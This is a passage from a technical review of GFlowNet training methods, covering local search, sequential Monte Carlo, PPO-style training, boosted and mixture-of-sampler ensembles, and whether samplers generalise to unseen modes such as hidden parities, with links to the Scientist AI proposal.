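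*Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2024) starts from an object the sampler has built. The backward policy removes some of its parts, and the forward policy rebuilds it. The search keeps the new object if its reward is higher, or, in another version, accepts it with a probability that depends on the rewards. This works well for improving an object whose first half is sound, but less well for crossing a wide trough. On the 40-bit target with peaks at all zeros and all ones, suppose the sampler samples only around the all-zeros peak, where each bit is 1 about a tenth of the time. If the search removes the last 20 bits, the forward policy rebuilds them all as ones about once in 10^20 attempts. The result would be half zeros and half ones, which has the lowest possible reward, so a search that keeps only improvements would reject it.

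Sequential Monte Carlo works on a population of partial objects, called particles. At each step, it extends every particle, weights it by how promising it looks, then copies the particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. In *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (2025), Choi, Mittal and colleagues extend the particles with the learned policy and weight them with a learned estimate of their future value. The main sampler then trains on the surviving particles. This shifts effort towards promising branches before any object is complete, which can help a great deal when the estimates are roughly right.

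However, resampling depends on flow estimates, which can be wrong or uninformative. In the collapsed two-bit sampler, the learned flow through the partial string 1 is 0.00001 instead of 10, so resampling would probably replace a particle that started with 1 with a copy of one that started with 0. On the needle target, the estimates would not favor any partial string over another until the last bit.

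da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, replace most of the construction with a Markov chain over finished objects. At each update, the backward policy removes one part from an object and the forward policy adds one. The number of network evaluations per update stays constant, whereas building a set of 128 items from scratch takes 128 steps. A further loss on partial objects trains the rest of the construction, so the network can still build new samples from nothing.

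Such a chain moves slowly, and its successive objects resemble one another. The method therefore runs many chains and compares the variation within each chain to the variation between chains. If the ratio, known as R-hat, exceeds 1.1, all the chains restart from fresh samples of the current policy. On sets of 64 items chosen from 128, training converged much faster with restarts than without. The advantage over a standard GFlowNet grew as objects took more steps to construct, but shrank as the reward required more computation.

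R-hat helps detect chains that are stuck in different places. But if every chain is in the same mode, they agree and the ratio stays near 1, even when the policy has missed another mode. A restart draws on that same policy. The experiments don't test this weakness directly, because they measure how quickly training converges, how often each item appears, how well the samples predict new data and how good the best objects are. The set task also has no separated modes, since each item contributes to the reward independently.

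Younis and colleagues see a common limit in the existing remedies for a single sampler, which is that all the training paths come from, or start from, one set of learned parameters. If the sampler with those parameters misses the same regions as the guide, a more sophisticated guide may not help.

### How well does nearly on-policy training do?

Zykova-Myzina and colleagues challenge the assumption that GFlowNets need off-policy data. They use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws a batch of paths from the current policy, makes several updates on those paths, and then discards the batch. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move the policy far from the one that drew the paths.

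In the 2021 GFlowNet experiments, PPO was slow to find all the modes. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues argue that PPO was optimizing the wrong objective. If a policy receives only the logarithm of the final reward, its best strategy is to build the highest-scoring object every time. On the two-bit target, a policy that always generates 00 would receive log 9, or 2.20, while a correct sampler would average 1.98.

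At each step, Ent-PPO also adds the log backward probability and subtracts the log forward probability. The always-00 policy still has a return of 2.20, but a correct sampler now has a return of log 20, or 3.00. The average corrected return is log Z minus the reverse divergence, so maximising it minimises the same divergence as on-policy trajectory balance.

The updates differ in quality. A second network predicts the return still to come from each partial object, and training compares that prediction with what happened after each step. A step that leads to a better result than predicted gets credit, while the steps before and after it get little. Trajectory balance instead applies one error to the whole path. In the experiments, adding such a predictor greatly improved even a basic policy-gradient method.

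The smaller tests allowed an exact comparison with the target. They included a four-dimensional HyperGrid with 20 cells per side (160,000 cells), a DNA design task with 65,536 sequences and a small-molecule design task with 161,051 molecules. Training used 500,000 paths on the grid, 3.2 million on the DNA task and 800,000 on the molecules, with three seeds each. Even with one update per batch, the method matched or beat trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance on all three. Further updates on the same batch made it more efficient, and it kept its lead when the older losses were also trained with four updates per batch.

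The gap was wider on larger molecules. On a task with molecules of up to nine heavy atoms, trajectory balance reached about the same lower bound on log Z as Ent-PPO but did much worse on a measure based on held-out molecules, apparently because it had missed parts of the target. That result comes from five seeds, with 128,000 training paths per run.

PPO does less well on the Ising model. All the GFlowNets in the next table trained on 12.8 million paths with gradual cooling, using three seeds.

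| Training method | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Magnetisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 309.53 | 525.82 | 0.980 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 309.53 | 537.09 | 0.980 |
| Trajectory balance | 310.47 | 310.51 | 0.006 |
| Ent-PPO, two updates per batch | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.013 |

Ent-PPO and trajectory balance performed almost equally, and both covered the two modes. Detailed balance and subtrajectory balance lost one of the modes under the same cooling schedule. A low temperature and a wide barrier were therefore not enough to cause collapse, which also depended on the loss. This fits the results for NRD and suggests that researchers sometimes blame exploration for failures that better updates could fix.

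But the study doesn't show that off-policy data are unnecessary. On the molecular-graph tasks, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues compared Ent-PPO with the older losses trained on-policy, because adding random steps had made the older losses perform slightly worse. The older losses also had no replay buffer, teacher or local search, and a fair test of off-policy training would give them at least one of these.

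The trough on their main HyperGrid also had a reward of 0.001, ten times higher than in Malek and colleagues' experiments, which could matter. In further tests, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues compared Ent-PPO with trust region policy optimization, a related on-policy algorithm. Trust region policy optimization converged fairly quickly with a trough reward of 0.01, but at 0.001 it was slower or failed to get as close to the target within 640,000 paths. Ent-PPO did better in both cases, but they didn't test it at 0.0001, where on-policy trajectory balance never left the first corner.

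Better credit assignment can help a sampler reach more of the target, because small rewards along the way have more effect on training. It can't help where there are no such rewards. On the two-bit target, a policy that starts with 1 once in a million attempts will rarely receive the rewards for strings that start with 1.

PPO also cannot learn from examples found by outside sources, such as a theory proposed by a human scientist. Its updates depend on the ratio between the new policy's probability for a step and the probability under the policy that sampled the path. No policy sampled the scientist's theory, and the current sampler might have produced it once in a trillion attempts. Trajectory balance can train on that theory directly. The Scientist AI proposal relies on human theories to make up for gaps in exploration, so for that proposal this ability is a stronger reason to keep an off-policy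 loss than any of the benchmark results.

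## Do several samplers find more modes than one?

Replay buffers, auxiliary explorers and local search all help a single sampler cover the whole target. Another approach uses several samplers, lets each cover part of the target, and draws the final samples from all of them. Extra samplers help little if they find the same modes, so these methods differ mainly in how they get the samplers to cover different ones.

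### Training samplers in sequence

Boosted GFlowNets, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues introduced in November 2025, train one at a time. After the first sampler finishes training, its parameters are frozen. The part of an object's reward that it already covers equals its learned Z times its probability of producing that object. The next sampler trains on the remaining reward.

The collapsed two-bit sampler has learned Z = 10, so it covers all of the reward of 00 (10 × 0.9 = 9) and of 01 (10 × 0.1 = 1). It covers almost none of the rewards of 11 and 10, so a second sampler, starting untrained, trains on rewards of about 9 for 11 and 1 for 10, and also learns Z = 10. To draw a string, one picks a sampler with probability proportional to its Z (here 10/20 each) and runs it. Both 00 and 11 then come up with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which matches their target probability of 9/20.

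The loss comes in two versions. The target-residual version compares the new sampler's flow with the reward that the frozen samplers leave uncovered. The flow-additive version adds the new sampler's flow to the frozen samplers' flows and compares the sum with the full reward. Suppose an object has a reward of 9, the frozen samplers cover 8, and the new one contributes 0.1 instead of 1. The target-residual loss is (log 0.1)², or 5.3, while the flow-additive loss is (log 0.9)², or 0.01. The target-residual loss gives a stronger signal, but it is undefined wherever the frozen samplers already match or exceed the reward, so training has to work around those objects.

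Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested the flow-additive version on three targets on a 31 by 31 grid. The single sampler and the boosted ones had the same total of 10,000 training rounds. The table shows their average errors over six seeds, for runs without random steps, converted to total variation distance.

| Target | One sampler | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Two moons | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
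| Eight Gaussians | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On Rings, the first sampler found only the inner ring and the second found the outer one. Every sampler started from the same random seed, so a lucky new start doesn't explain the gain. More likely, an untrained policy still reaches the outer ring occasionally, and the inner ring no longer attracts it. Boosting helped much less on the eight Gaussians. When 30% of training steps were random, one sampler and three boosted samplers both ended at about 0.48.

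The peptide experiment counted distinct peptides that a classifier rated at least 94% likely to be active against some microbe. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Random steps | One sampler | Two, target-residual | Two, flow-additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 2,672 | 41 |
| 10% | 70,363 | 113,658 | 72,602 |
| 20% | 14,872 | 59,537 | 6,067 |
| 30% | 4,958 | 59,787 | 163 |

The target-residual version beat the single sampler in every row, but results varied widely between seeds. At 10% random steps, the standard deviations were about 105,000 for one sampler and 79,000 for two, so the gain there means little. The gain at 30% is much clearer. The flow-additive version, which had worked well on Rings, did worse than a single sampler in the last two rows.

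Boosting is also slow because the samplers must be trained one after another, and training each new one requires computing the flow of every frozen sampler for each object drawn.

### Dividing the target among samplers trained together

Younis and colleagues train all the samplers at once. In their Mixture of GFlowNets, a small classifier network gives sampler k a share $f_k(x)$ of each object x. The shares of an object add up to 1, and sampler k trains on the reward $R(x)f_k(x)$.

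If every sampler learns its own target exactly, sampler k produces x with probability $R(x)f_k(x)/Z_k$, where $Z_k$ is the sum of its rewards. Picking samplers in proportion to $Z_k$ then gives

$$P(x)=\sum_k\frac{Z_k}{\sum_j Z_j}\cdot\frac{R(x)f_k(x)}{Z_k}=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_j Z_j}\sum_k f_k(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}.$$

Each $Z_k$ cancels, and the shares of x add up to 1. For the same reason, the $Z_j$ add up to the total reward Z. The proof works for any shares, so a badly chosen division can slow down training but doesn't bias the result.

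Suppose the classifier gives sampler A 90% of the strings that start with 0 and 20% of those that start with 1, and gives sampler B the rest.

| String | Full reward | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 9 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 9 |

The mixture picks A 55% of the time. It produces 11 with the correct probability, 0.55 × 1.8/11 + 0.45 × 7.2/9 = 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45, although neither sampler alone matches the target.

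The classifier learns to predict which sampler produced each object. The sampler that produces an object most often gets the largest share of that object's reward, so it learns to produce the object even more often. The shares are nearly equal at the start, and chance differences in the early samples determine which sampler ends up with which region.

A sampler may rarely visit its assigned region, so a second version, MoGX, has the samplers exchange paths. In each round, every sampler sends up to 128 of its 1,024 paths to the samplers that the classifier rates as a better match. Like other off-policy paths, these need no reweighting.

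Younis and colleagues checked the proof with four exchange-trained samplers on a grid with 1,024 modes. Each sampler covered a different, patchy subset of the modes. The mixture's divergence from the target was 0.00015, at least 50 times lower than any single sampler's. Four million draws from a perfect sampler would show a divergence of about 0.00013 from sampling noise alone, so the mixture was close to exact.

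A learned division can also fail by splitting a single mode. In *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, Belieni and colleagues (2026) show three samplers that divide the inner ring of a two-ring target among themselves while none of them samples the outer ring. They fix this by ranking the samplers. A lower-ranked sampler can't reach zero loss while it still produces objects that a higher-ranked one covers, so it must produce other objects to do so, and in their example it finds the outer ring. The failure occurred in their own system with the ranking switched off. Mixture of GFlowNets doesn't rank its samplers either, so it might fail in the same way, but this example isn't direct evidence that it does.

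### Six landscapes and a fixed budget

The main experiments use a ten-dimensional HyperGrid with six reward landscapes. The grid has ten cells per side for the original landscape and 16 for the other five, which gives each of those five about 1.1 trillion cells.

| Landscape | Where the reward lies |
|---|---|
| Original | Near the 1,024 corners |
| Cosine | On a regular lattice of peaks |
| Sparse | On 1,023 single cells, with a constant tiny reward elsewhere |
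| Bitwise XOR | On cells whose coordinates obey a parity rule |
| Multiplicative coprime | On cells whose coordinates have suitable prime factors |
| Conditional multi-scale | On cells whose fine position obeys rules set by their coarse position |

The last three come in tiers, with higher rewards for cells that meet stricter conditions. The parity rule requires an even number of 1s in each binary place, counted across all the coordinates. With three coordinates, the cell (3, 5, 6) qualifies, because 0011, 0101 and 0110 have two 1s in each of the last three places and none in the first. Changing any single coordinate breaks the full rule, so no qualifying cell has a qualifying neighbour, and a sampler has to learn the rule to find such cells efficiently.

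Younis and colleagues compared populations of 2 to 64 samplers, with four seeds each and a fixed total of 262 million paths. They tested both versions of the mixture against independent samplers, an evolutionary method and data-parallel training. Data-parallel training averages the updates of all the networks, so they act as one sampler with a larger batch. They scored each method by the number of distinct modes it found at any point in training.

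On most landscapes, the mixtures found more modes as the population grew, while data-parallel and independent training used their paths less efficiently. The gap was widest on the parity and multi-scale landscapes, where the exchange version kept its coverage in larger populations while the independent and data-parallel samplers lost up to nine-tenths of theirs. Removing the replay buffer did not change the ranking.

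The fixed budget makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Each network gets 128,000 updates with two samplers but only 4,000 with 64. Data-parallel training therefore declines partly because its one sampler is trained far less, not only because its reachable set is too small. Where the exchange version only maintains its coverage, the benefit of using 64 samplers is speed. At the reported time per update on the original landscape, a run takes about 27 hours with two samplers and 1.6 hours with 64. The comparison also lacks a single sampler trained on the full budget, because the single-sampler runs stopped at 131 million paths.

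A high parity count means that a population keeps landing on new cells that satisfy the parity rule, but it doesn't show that the population covers all of them. If the rule applies to all ten coordinates and all four binary places, about 69 billion cells satisfy it, and 262 million paths could visit at most 0.4% of them.

The advantage also depends on the loss, and all these results used trajectory balance. With subtrajectory balance, independent samplers barely declined on the parity landscape, and at 64 members all four methods tested were within 7% of each other. The mixture's one clear gain with this loss was on the original landscape with 16 members, where it found 100 of the 1,024 modes, compared with 34 for data-parallel training and 17 for independent samplers. With detailed balance, exchanging paths reduced the number of modes found. In populations of up to 16 on the original landscape,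 the exchange version found 17 to 51 modes, while the other methods found 95 to 229.

### The wheat-breeding task

Younis and colleagues also tested the methods on a plant-breeding problem. A design specifies which of 20 positions in a wheat genome carry a beneficial variant. The positions form ten pairs, and a pair is satisfied if exactly one of its two positions has the variant, so 2^10 = 1,024 designs satisfy every pair. The reward also includes a penalty, based on a real genetic map, for variants that breeding is unlikely to combine.

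With 64 samplers and the same budget, the exchange version found 39% of the optima, independent samplers found 31%, and data-parallel training found 20%. The exchange version found the most optima at every population size. The classifier without exchange only matched independent samplers, which Younis and colleagues attribute to the shape of the reward. The improvement on this task therefore came from sharing paths.

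However, the space has only about a million designs (twenty positions with two options each), and uniform random sampling would find all 1,024 optima within about eight million draws on average, or 3% of the budget. The penalty gives some optima lower rewards than others, and a correct sampler would produce those less often, which may explain part of the shortfall. The task is useful for ranking ways to coordinate samplers, but it provides little evidence about searching a space too large to list.

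### Why more samplers did not help on the sparse landscape

On the sparse landscape, no method gained from a larger population. Every coordinate of a rewarded cell is either 1 or 14, and the surrounding rewards give no guidance towards these cells. A uniform random draw of 262 million cells would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the 1,023 rewarded cells.

Dividing the space among samplers doesn't improve those odds. Suppose one of M cells is rewarded. A sampler that draws N cells uniformly at random hits it N/M times on average. If K samplers split the space and the budget equally, the one whose region contains the rewarded cell makes N/K draws from M/K cells, which again gives N/M hits on average. Dividing the space saves effort only when samplers would otherwise keep returning to modes already found. The classifier reduces the reward of objects that other samplers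 produce. Since no share exceeds 1, it never raises the reward of an undiscovered mode above its original value.

The evolutionary method was the only one to find every sparse mode, and it did so only in populations of up to eight. Ikram, Pan and Liu (2024), in *Evolution Guided Generative Flow Networks*, designed it to give one ordinary GFlowNet better training paths. A population of policies draws samples, and the policies with the highest average reward survive unchanged. The method replaces the others by mixing the weights of existing policies and adding random noise. The population's paths go into a replay buffer, and the GFlowNet learns from them by trajectory balance or another standard loss. The finished sampler is a single network, so it needs no mixture weights.

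Ikram and colleagues tested their method on grids with three to five dimensions and 20 cells per side. Its lead over a standard GFlowNet with a replay buffer grew as the grid gained dimensions and as the trough reward fell from 0.001 to 0.00001. The buffer improved results when combined with mutation, but not on its own.

Mutation changes a policy's weights all at once, so the policy can head consistently for a distant cell, as with Thompson sampling. In the version that Younis and colleagues adapted, a single mutation made a policy so predictable that 1,024 samples landed on only two distinct cells. With two networks, one of them mutated, two cells per round would come to about 256,000 of the trillion cells over the whole run, too few to explain the success. The mutated policies may instead sample cells with repeated coordinates more often, and the sparse modes are such cells, but the experiment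 doesn't isolate the cause.

The same predictability makes large populations wasteful, because most of each batch is duplicates. The main sampler also gets fewer updates as more of the fixed budget goes to the population. The original method drew only a few paths per policy, so the decline beyond eight networks may be partly due to the adapted version's larger batches.

### Choosing the regions by hand

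A mixture does not need a learned classifier if someone chooses the regions in advance. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) divide objects by a simple count, such as the number of parts, and block any step that would make a sampler's region unreachable. On the two-bit target, counting ones gives three regions: 00, 01 and 10 together, and 11. The sampler for 11 can only write 1 twice, so it finds the missing mode on its first attempt. The learned Z values should be 9, 2 and 9, and the mixture is again correct.

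This forces every region to receive samples, which the classifier of Younis and colleagues can't guarantee, but it doesn't find a mode inside a region. On the 40-bit needle target, dividing strings into three groups by their number of ones would usually leave the needle among billions of others. The regions also can't be arbitrary. da Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a partial object can still be completed within a region is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. It is easy when the region depends only on how many parts belong to a chosen set.

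All the regions can share one network, which receives the region's number as an extra input, so each training step takes about as long as for an ordinary GFlowNet. On a set-building task, the method needed less than half as many updates to reach the same accuracy. It also usually converged faster than Boosted GFlowNets, which took up to 1.6 times as long per step. On HyperGrid, dividing cells by their distance from the start helped about as much as giving each of the four modes its own region, so the experimenter doesn't need to know where the modes are. The tests were small, with three runs each and batches of 64 paths, and did not include the classifier-based mixture.

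### What happens when a member's Z is wrong?

The proofs assume that each sampler has learned its Z exactly. If they all overestimate Z by the same factor, the errors cancel, but unequal errors change how often the mixture picks each sampler. Suppose one sampler covers the strings that start with 0, another covers those that start with 1, and both are perfect except that the second overestimates log Z by 1. Its estimate of Z is then 27.2 instead of 10, so the mixture picks it 73% of the time. The string 11 gets 66% of the samples and 00 gets 24%, although each should get 45%.

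An incomplete sampler distorts the mixture less. If the second sampler produced only 11 and never 10, it would learn Z = 9, and the mixture would give 00 and 11 about 47% each. *Boosted GFlowNets* covers this case with a proof that when each sampler is exact on what it covers, everything the ensemble has found keeps its correct relative weight.

Errors are more likely on objects that the samplers share. In the earlier division, sampler A was responsible for 20% of the reward of 11. If A never produced strings that start with 1, that 20% would be missing, and the mixture would give 11 only 40% of the samples while 00 got 50%. Further training should shrink this error, because B produces all of these strings and the classifier would learn to assign A's share to B.

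Boosting cannot correct a frozen sampler that gives a string too much flow. If the first sampler's flow to 00 were 12 instead of 9, later samplers could add flow elsewhere but could not subtract any from 00. Even if the flows to the other three strings were exactly right, 00 would get 12/23, or 52%, of the samples.

da Silva and colleagues compared learned and true Z values on a grid small enough to list. The values were accurate for regions with a substantial share of the reward and quite wrong for nearly empty ones, with little effect on the mixture. Underestimating a region that holds almost nothing is harmless, but a large overestimate would not be. If two regions had log Z values of 1 and 2 and a third had −10, the third should get about one sample in 220,000. An error of +10 in its log Z would raise that to one in eleven.

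## Can a sampler predict modes it has never visited?

The case for training a network rather than just running a search rests on the hope that modes have something in common. A network that has learned the pattern in some modes might assign probability to others before any training path reaches them. Malek and colleagues' chain rules this out by design because its table stores a separate number for every state. A neural network shares weights across states, which makes this kind of generalization possible.

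This kind of prediction differs from exploration, in which the sampler learns about a mode by landing on it, and from generalizing across targets, where one network serves many problems of the same type. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) demonstrates the latter on the task of sampling evenly from all tables of 0s and 1s with given row and column totals. One network, trained on a pool of such totals, reached a median effective sample size of 99.8% on 1,190 new sets of totals. On the 56 sets hardest for hand-designed samplers, it raised the median from 10.3% to 94.1%. It can do this because a partly filled table leaves a smaller table to fill, so each training problem contains many others. But every valid table has the same reward, so the result provides little evidence about isolated peaks within one target.

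### Repeated blocks and random strings

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. In the block target, the high-reward strings are the 32 that repeat a five-bit block four times, such as 01101 01101 01101 01101. In the random target, they are 32 strings picked at random. In both targets, each high-reward string has a reward of 32,767 and every other string has a reward of 1, so the 32 strings account for exactly half of the total reward. A uniformly random draw hits one of them on average once in 32,768 draws.

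A correct sampler for the block target chooses the first five bits by coin flips. It then copies the first bit with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.83, and the probability keeps rising towards 1 as long as every copy has matched. Almost the whole policy is a single rule, "copy the bit five places back". A few examples are enough to identify this rule, because three random strings would all follow it only about once in 35 trillion attempts.

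On the random target, examples of some modes don't help a sampler predict the others. Even when 31 of the 32 modes are known, the last is equally likely to be any of the million or so remaining strings. Finding all 32 therefore requires scoring about 97% of the strings on average, whatever network the sampler uses.

A sampler still has to explore on the block target, but far less than on the random target. Suppose it has collapsed onto strings that start with 0, and a tenth of its training steps are random. If the copying rule carries over to blocks that start with 1, about one path in 80 lands on a new mode. On the random target, a sampler in the same position has no rule to carry over. If half of the chosen strings start with 1 and the sampler picks 0 or 1 with equal probability for each remaining bit, about one path in 655,000 lands on a new mode.

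Whether copying carries over to unvisited modes depends on the network's design. In every mode the collapsed sampler has visited, bits 1, 6, 11 and 16 are all 0, so "copy the first bit" and "always write 0 here" fit those modes equally well. A network that applies the same weights at every position has some bias toward copying, because copying also works for the other four bits of the block, while a network with separate weights for each position has no such bias.

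### Experiments that hide part of the target

An ordinary training run can't show whether a sampler predicted a mode or found it by exploring. *GFlowState* (2026) describes a sampler on a 20 by 20 grid with a mode near each corner. The sampler found the mode nearest the start first, the opposite one after about 4,500 rounds and the last two after about 5,000. A network that had seen one mode where both coordinates were low and another where both were high might well predict modes at the other two corners, and the short gap before the last two were found is consistent with that. But the sampler was also travelling further by then, so exploration alone could explain the gap.

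A cleaner test withholds some objects from training and then computes the probability the sampler gives them. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues (2024), in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks*, ran this test on grids with nine modes and between 64 and 900 cells. They hid about three-quarters of the cells at random and trained only on paths that avoided them. Detailed balance came slightly closer to the full target than trajectory balance did. Krichel and colleagues suspect that learning a flow for each partial object helps, which trajectory balance doesn't do. That would fit Shen and colleagues' earlier finding that trajectory balance can give too little flow to a piece that high-reward objects share.

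Cells hidden at random usually have visible neighbours, so Krichel and colleagues also hid whole regions. In one run, no training path ended more than seven moves from the start, and the network still put the unseen modes in the right places. In another, on a larger grid with a limit of 12 moves, the network did much worse on cells with a coordinate of 14 or 15, probably because no path of 12 moves reaches those values. If the first grid had eight cells per side, as the limit of seven suggests, the training paths there still covered every value of each coordinate, and only the larger combinations were new.

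da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, give a starker example. Their sampler builds sets of a fixed size, and each item multiplies the reward by its own factor. Training never includes item 1. If the sets contain three of 32 items, 90.6% of all sets leave out item 1, so training can cover nine-tenths of the space. The sampler still failed to learn the target, while one with ordinary random steps succeeded. No network could have done better from those paths, because nothing in them depends on item 1's factor.

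In an older study, the largest of this kind, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) used all 72,296 graphs with up to seven nodes, each in one of two colours (*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*). The easiest of their three rewards depends on how many nodes have each colour. The next depends on how many nodes have an even number of neighbours of the opposite colour, and the hardest depends on groups of four nodes that are all connected to each other. They hid a tenth of the graphs by picking some with at least six nodes and removing them along with every graph that can be built from them.

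In one test, researchers drew graphs uniformly from the training set, traced random paths from them back to the start state, and trained the sampler on those paths. They then ranked the held-out graphs by the probability the sampler assigned to them. For comparison, they trained a network directly on the rewards.

| Reward | Rank correlation, direct training | Rank correlation, trajectory balance | Mean rank of the best hidden graphs if perfect | Mean rank, trajectory balance |
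|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour counts | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 62.7 |
| Neighbours | 0.98 | 0.96 | 23.5 | 43.4 |
| Groups of four | 0.92 | 0.88 | 7.0 | 18.1 |

The sampler ranked graphs it had never seen almost as well as direct training did. On the hardest reward, it ranked the best hidden graphs slightly better (18.1 against 21.5). Atanackovic and Bengio point out that a ranking doesn't show how much total probability the hidden graphs received, so a sampler with a perfect ranking might almost never produce one. They hid no graphs from samplers that trained on their own paths, so they didn't test the usual on-policy case.

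Another of their findings bears on this gap. A GFlowNet that can stop at any graph also makes an implicit estimate of that graph's reward, which is the flow through the graph times the probability of stopping there. When Atanackovic and Bengio trained on paths from other sources, the sampling distribution was sometimes badly wrong on the two harder rewards, yet the implicit rewards were still reasonable, even for hidden graphs. So a network can recognise a good object without having learned to build it. (On grids and bit strings, off-policy training also gave reasonable sampling distributions.)

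Shuffling the rewards among the graphs helps test what makes flows learnable. A network trained to predict the shuffled rewards made no progress for a while and then memorised them. A network trained to predict the correct forward policy for the shuffled rewards learned slowly, but without that initial delay. Some of the regularity in a GFlowNet's policy therefore comes from the steps used to build the graphs. A partial graph with many completions tends to have a large flow, whichever completions have high rewards. Learning this helps the network fit the target, but doesn't reveal where the modes are.

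They also tested bit strings with 60 randomly placed modes. Unlike in the random target above, the reward here roughly halves with each edit away from the nearest mode, so the rewards of nearby strings still indicate where a hidden mode is.

### What the theory can promise

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) bounds the number of training paths a sampler needs to reach a given accuracy. The bound grows with the number of partial and finished objects times the path length. For 20-bit strings, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 74 billion paths, leaving aside an unknown constant. The bound is the same for the block target and the random one because it ignores patterns in the reward. Since it is an upper limit, it is consistent with fast learning on the block target, but it can't explain why learning is fast there.

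da Silva and colleagues obtained the first guarantees tight enough to be informative. They trained on up to 30,000 paths and bounded the sampler's average error on small sets of objects (the FCS measure) for four tasks, including sets and DNA sequences. Further results in the paper suggest that guarantees get weaker as paths get longer and the target gets peakier, which describes a rugged target well. The guarantees also assume that training and test paths come from the same fixed distribution. A mode which that distribution reaches once in a million paths hardly affects them.

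The bound from Hu and colleagues allows for correct predictions. Its coverage factor counts only places where the forward and backward flows disagree, so an unvisited mode adds nothing to it if the network predicts the mode's flow correctly. But training data can't confirm the prediction. A given network also can't represent some patterns at all. The thesis *Streaming, distributed, and asynchronous amortized inference* presents a family of targets that no GFlowNet can approximate if a standard type of graph neural network computes its flows.

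### A short rule that is hard to learn

A target can also follow a short rule that the sampler fails to learn in training. Suppose ten of the 20 bits form a hidden group, and a string has a reward of 9 if the group contains an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. This kind of rule is called a parity, and someone who knew that could find the group by linear algebra from about 22 random strings and their rewards.

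Good strings are easy to find here, since half of all strings qualify, but they are hard to learn from. Among strings that agree on nine of the group's ten bits, exactly half are good, so a network that has identified nine of those bits predicts no better than one that has identified none. Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, and here no small step improves the predictions. A sampler that writes from left to right should flip a fair coin for every bit except the last one in the group, which has to depend on all nine of the group's earlier bits.

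*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites a lower bound under which stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, needs on the order of n^k samples to learn a parity of k unknown bits out of n. With k = 10, doubling n multiplies the requirement by about 1,000. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) finds a similar gap for another kind of hidden rule. A modest number of examples is enough to identify the rule, but an efficient learner that relies on averages over the data needs vastly more.

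Relying on average gradients is a problem because they are almost the same whichever parity is the target, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains. The same paper shows that parities can still be learned with small batches and specially prepared starting weights. Older lower bounds showed only that each algorithm must fail on some parity, which left open whether any particular parity was hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, settled this for networks with one hidden layer by proving that a form of gradient descent fails on every parity above a minimal size, including the parity of all the bits.

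These results all concern ordinary prediction, but a GFlowNet faces the same problem at the one step that depends on the group. Some form of partial credit helps. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers trained on worked solutions learned parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100, and the number of examples they needed hardly depended on the size of the group. A GFlowNet normally receives a reward only for the finished object, so it gets no such worked steps. The parity landscape that Younis and colleagues used is easier than a bare parity because it gives smaller rewards for meeting part of the rule.

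The rule can also be easier to learn when 0s and 1s are not equally common in the data. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) cites a proof that gradient descent can learn parities when the inputs are slightly biased. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, the ten-bit parity has a correlation of about 0.08 with each bit in the group and none with the others, a difference that could be detected from a few thousand strings. A behaviour policy that favours zeros might therefore make this target learnable for a GFlowNet, although an experimenter would have to suspect a parity to think of trying it.

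### Which case do scientific theories resemble?

A posterior over theories probably has patterns. The prior in the Scientist AI proposal favours short theories, which tend to reuse a small stock of laws and mechanisms. Evidence also often bears on one part of a theory at a time. For example, one experiment tests whether a compound breaks down, and another tests whether the product is poisonous. With thirty open questions of this kind, a network could learn how well the evidence supports each answer and then predict which of the billion combinations are probable, much as Krichel and colleagues' network placed modes at new combinations of familiar coordinates. In addition, a theory with one constant slightly wrong still predicts most of the data, whereas a parity with one bit wrong predicts nothing.

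However, a theory can have a short description and still be hard to find, as with parity. The parts of a theory can also depend on one another. In the wet-grass example, either rain or a sprinkler explains the observation, so evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. If exactly one of them were responsible and both were equally likely, knowing whether a theory includes one cause wouldn't help predict whether it fits, which is a parity of two bits. With many observations and possible causes, such dependencies can involve large groups, but they are rarely exact parities. Rain is more common than sprinklers in most places, and that kind of imbalance makes a parity learnable.

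A harder objection is that some facts can't be predicted from other facts. Whether a certain bacterium in the reservoir has an enzyme that breaks down the compound may be an accident of evolution, and knowing about a hundred other bacteria might help only a little. For facts like that, the posterior is more like the random target.

Real posteriors probably mix these cases. The experiments suggest that if the toxic theory joins a known reaction to a known poison, a sampler trained on other theories that contain each part has a fair chance of giving it a reasonable probability. If the theory depends on a mechanism that appears in no training theory, it is like item 1 in da Silva and colleagues' sets, and training on nine-tenths of all theories wouldn't help.

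## How well have these samplers done on posteriors over real hypotheses?

Researchers have trained GFlowNets on posteriors over causal graphs, evolutionary trees, and explanations written by language models. They can check results for the first two exactly on small problems. Work on the third has used far larger networks, but with much weaker checks on coverage.

### Causal graphs

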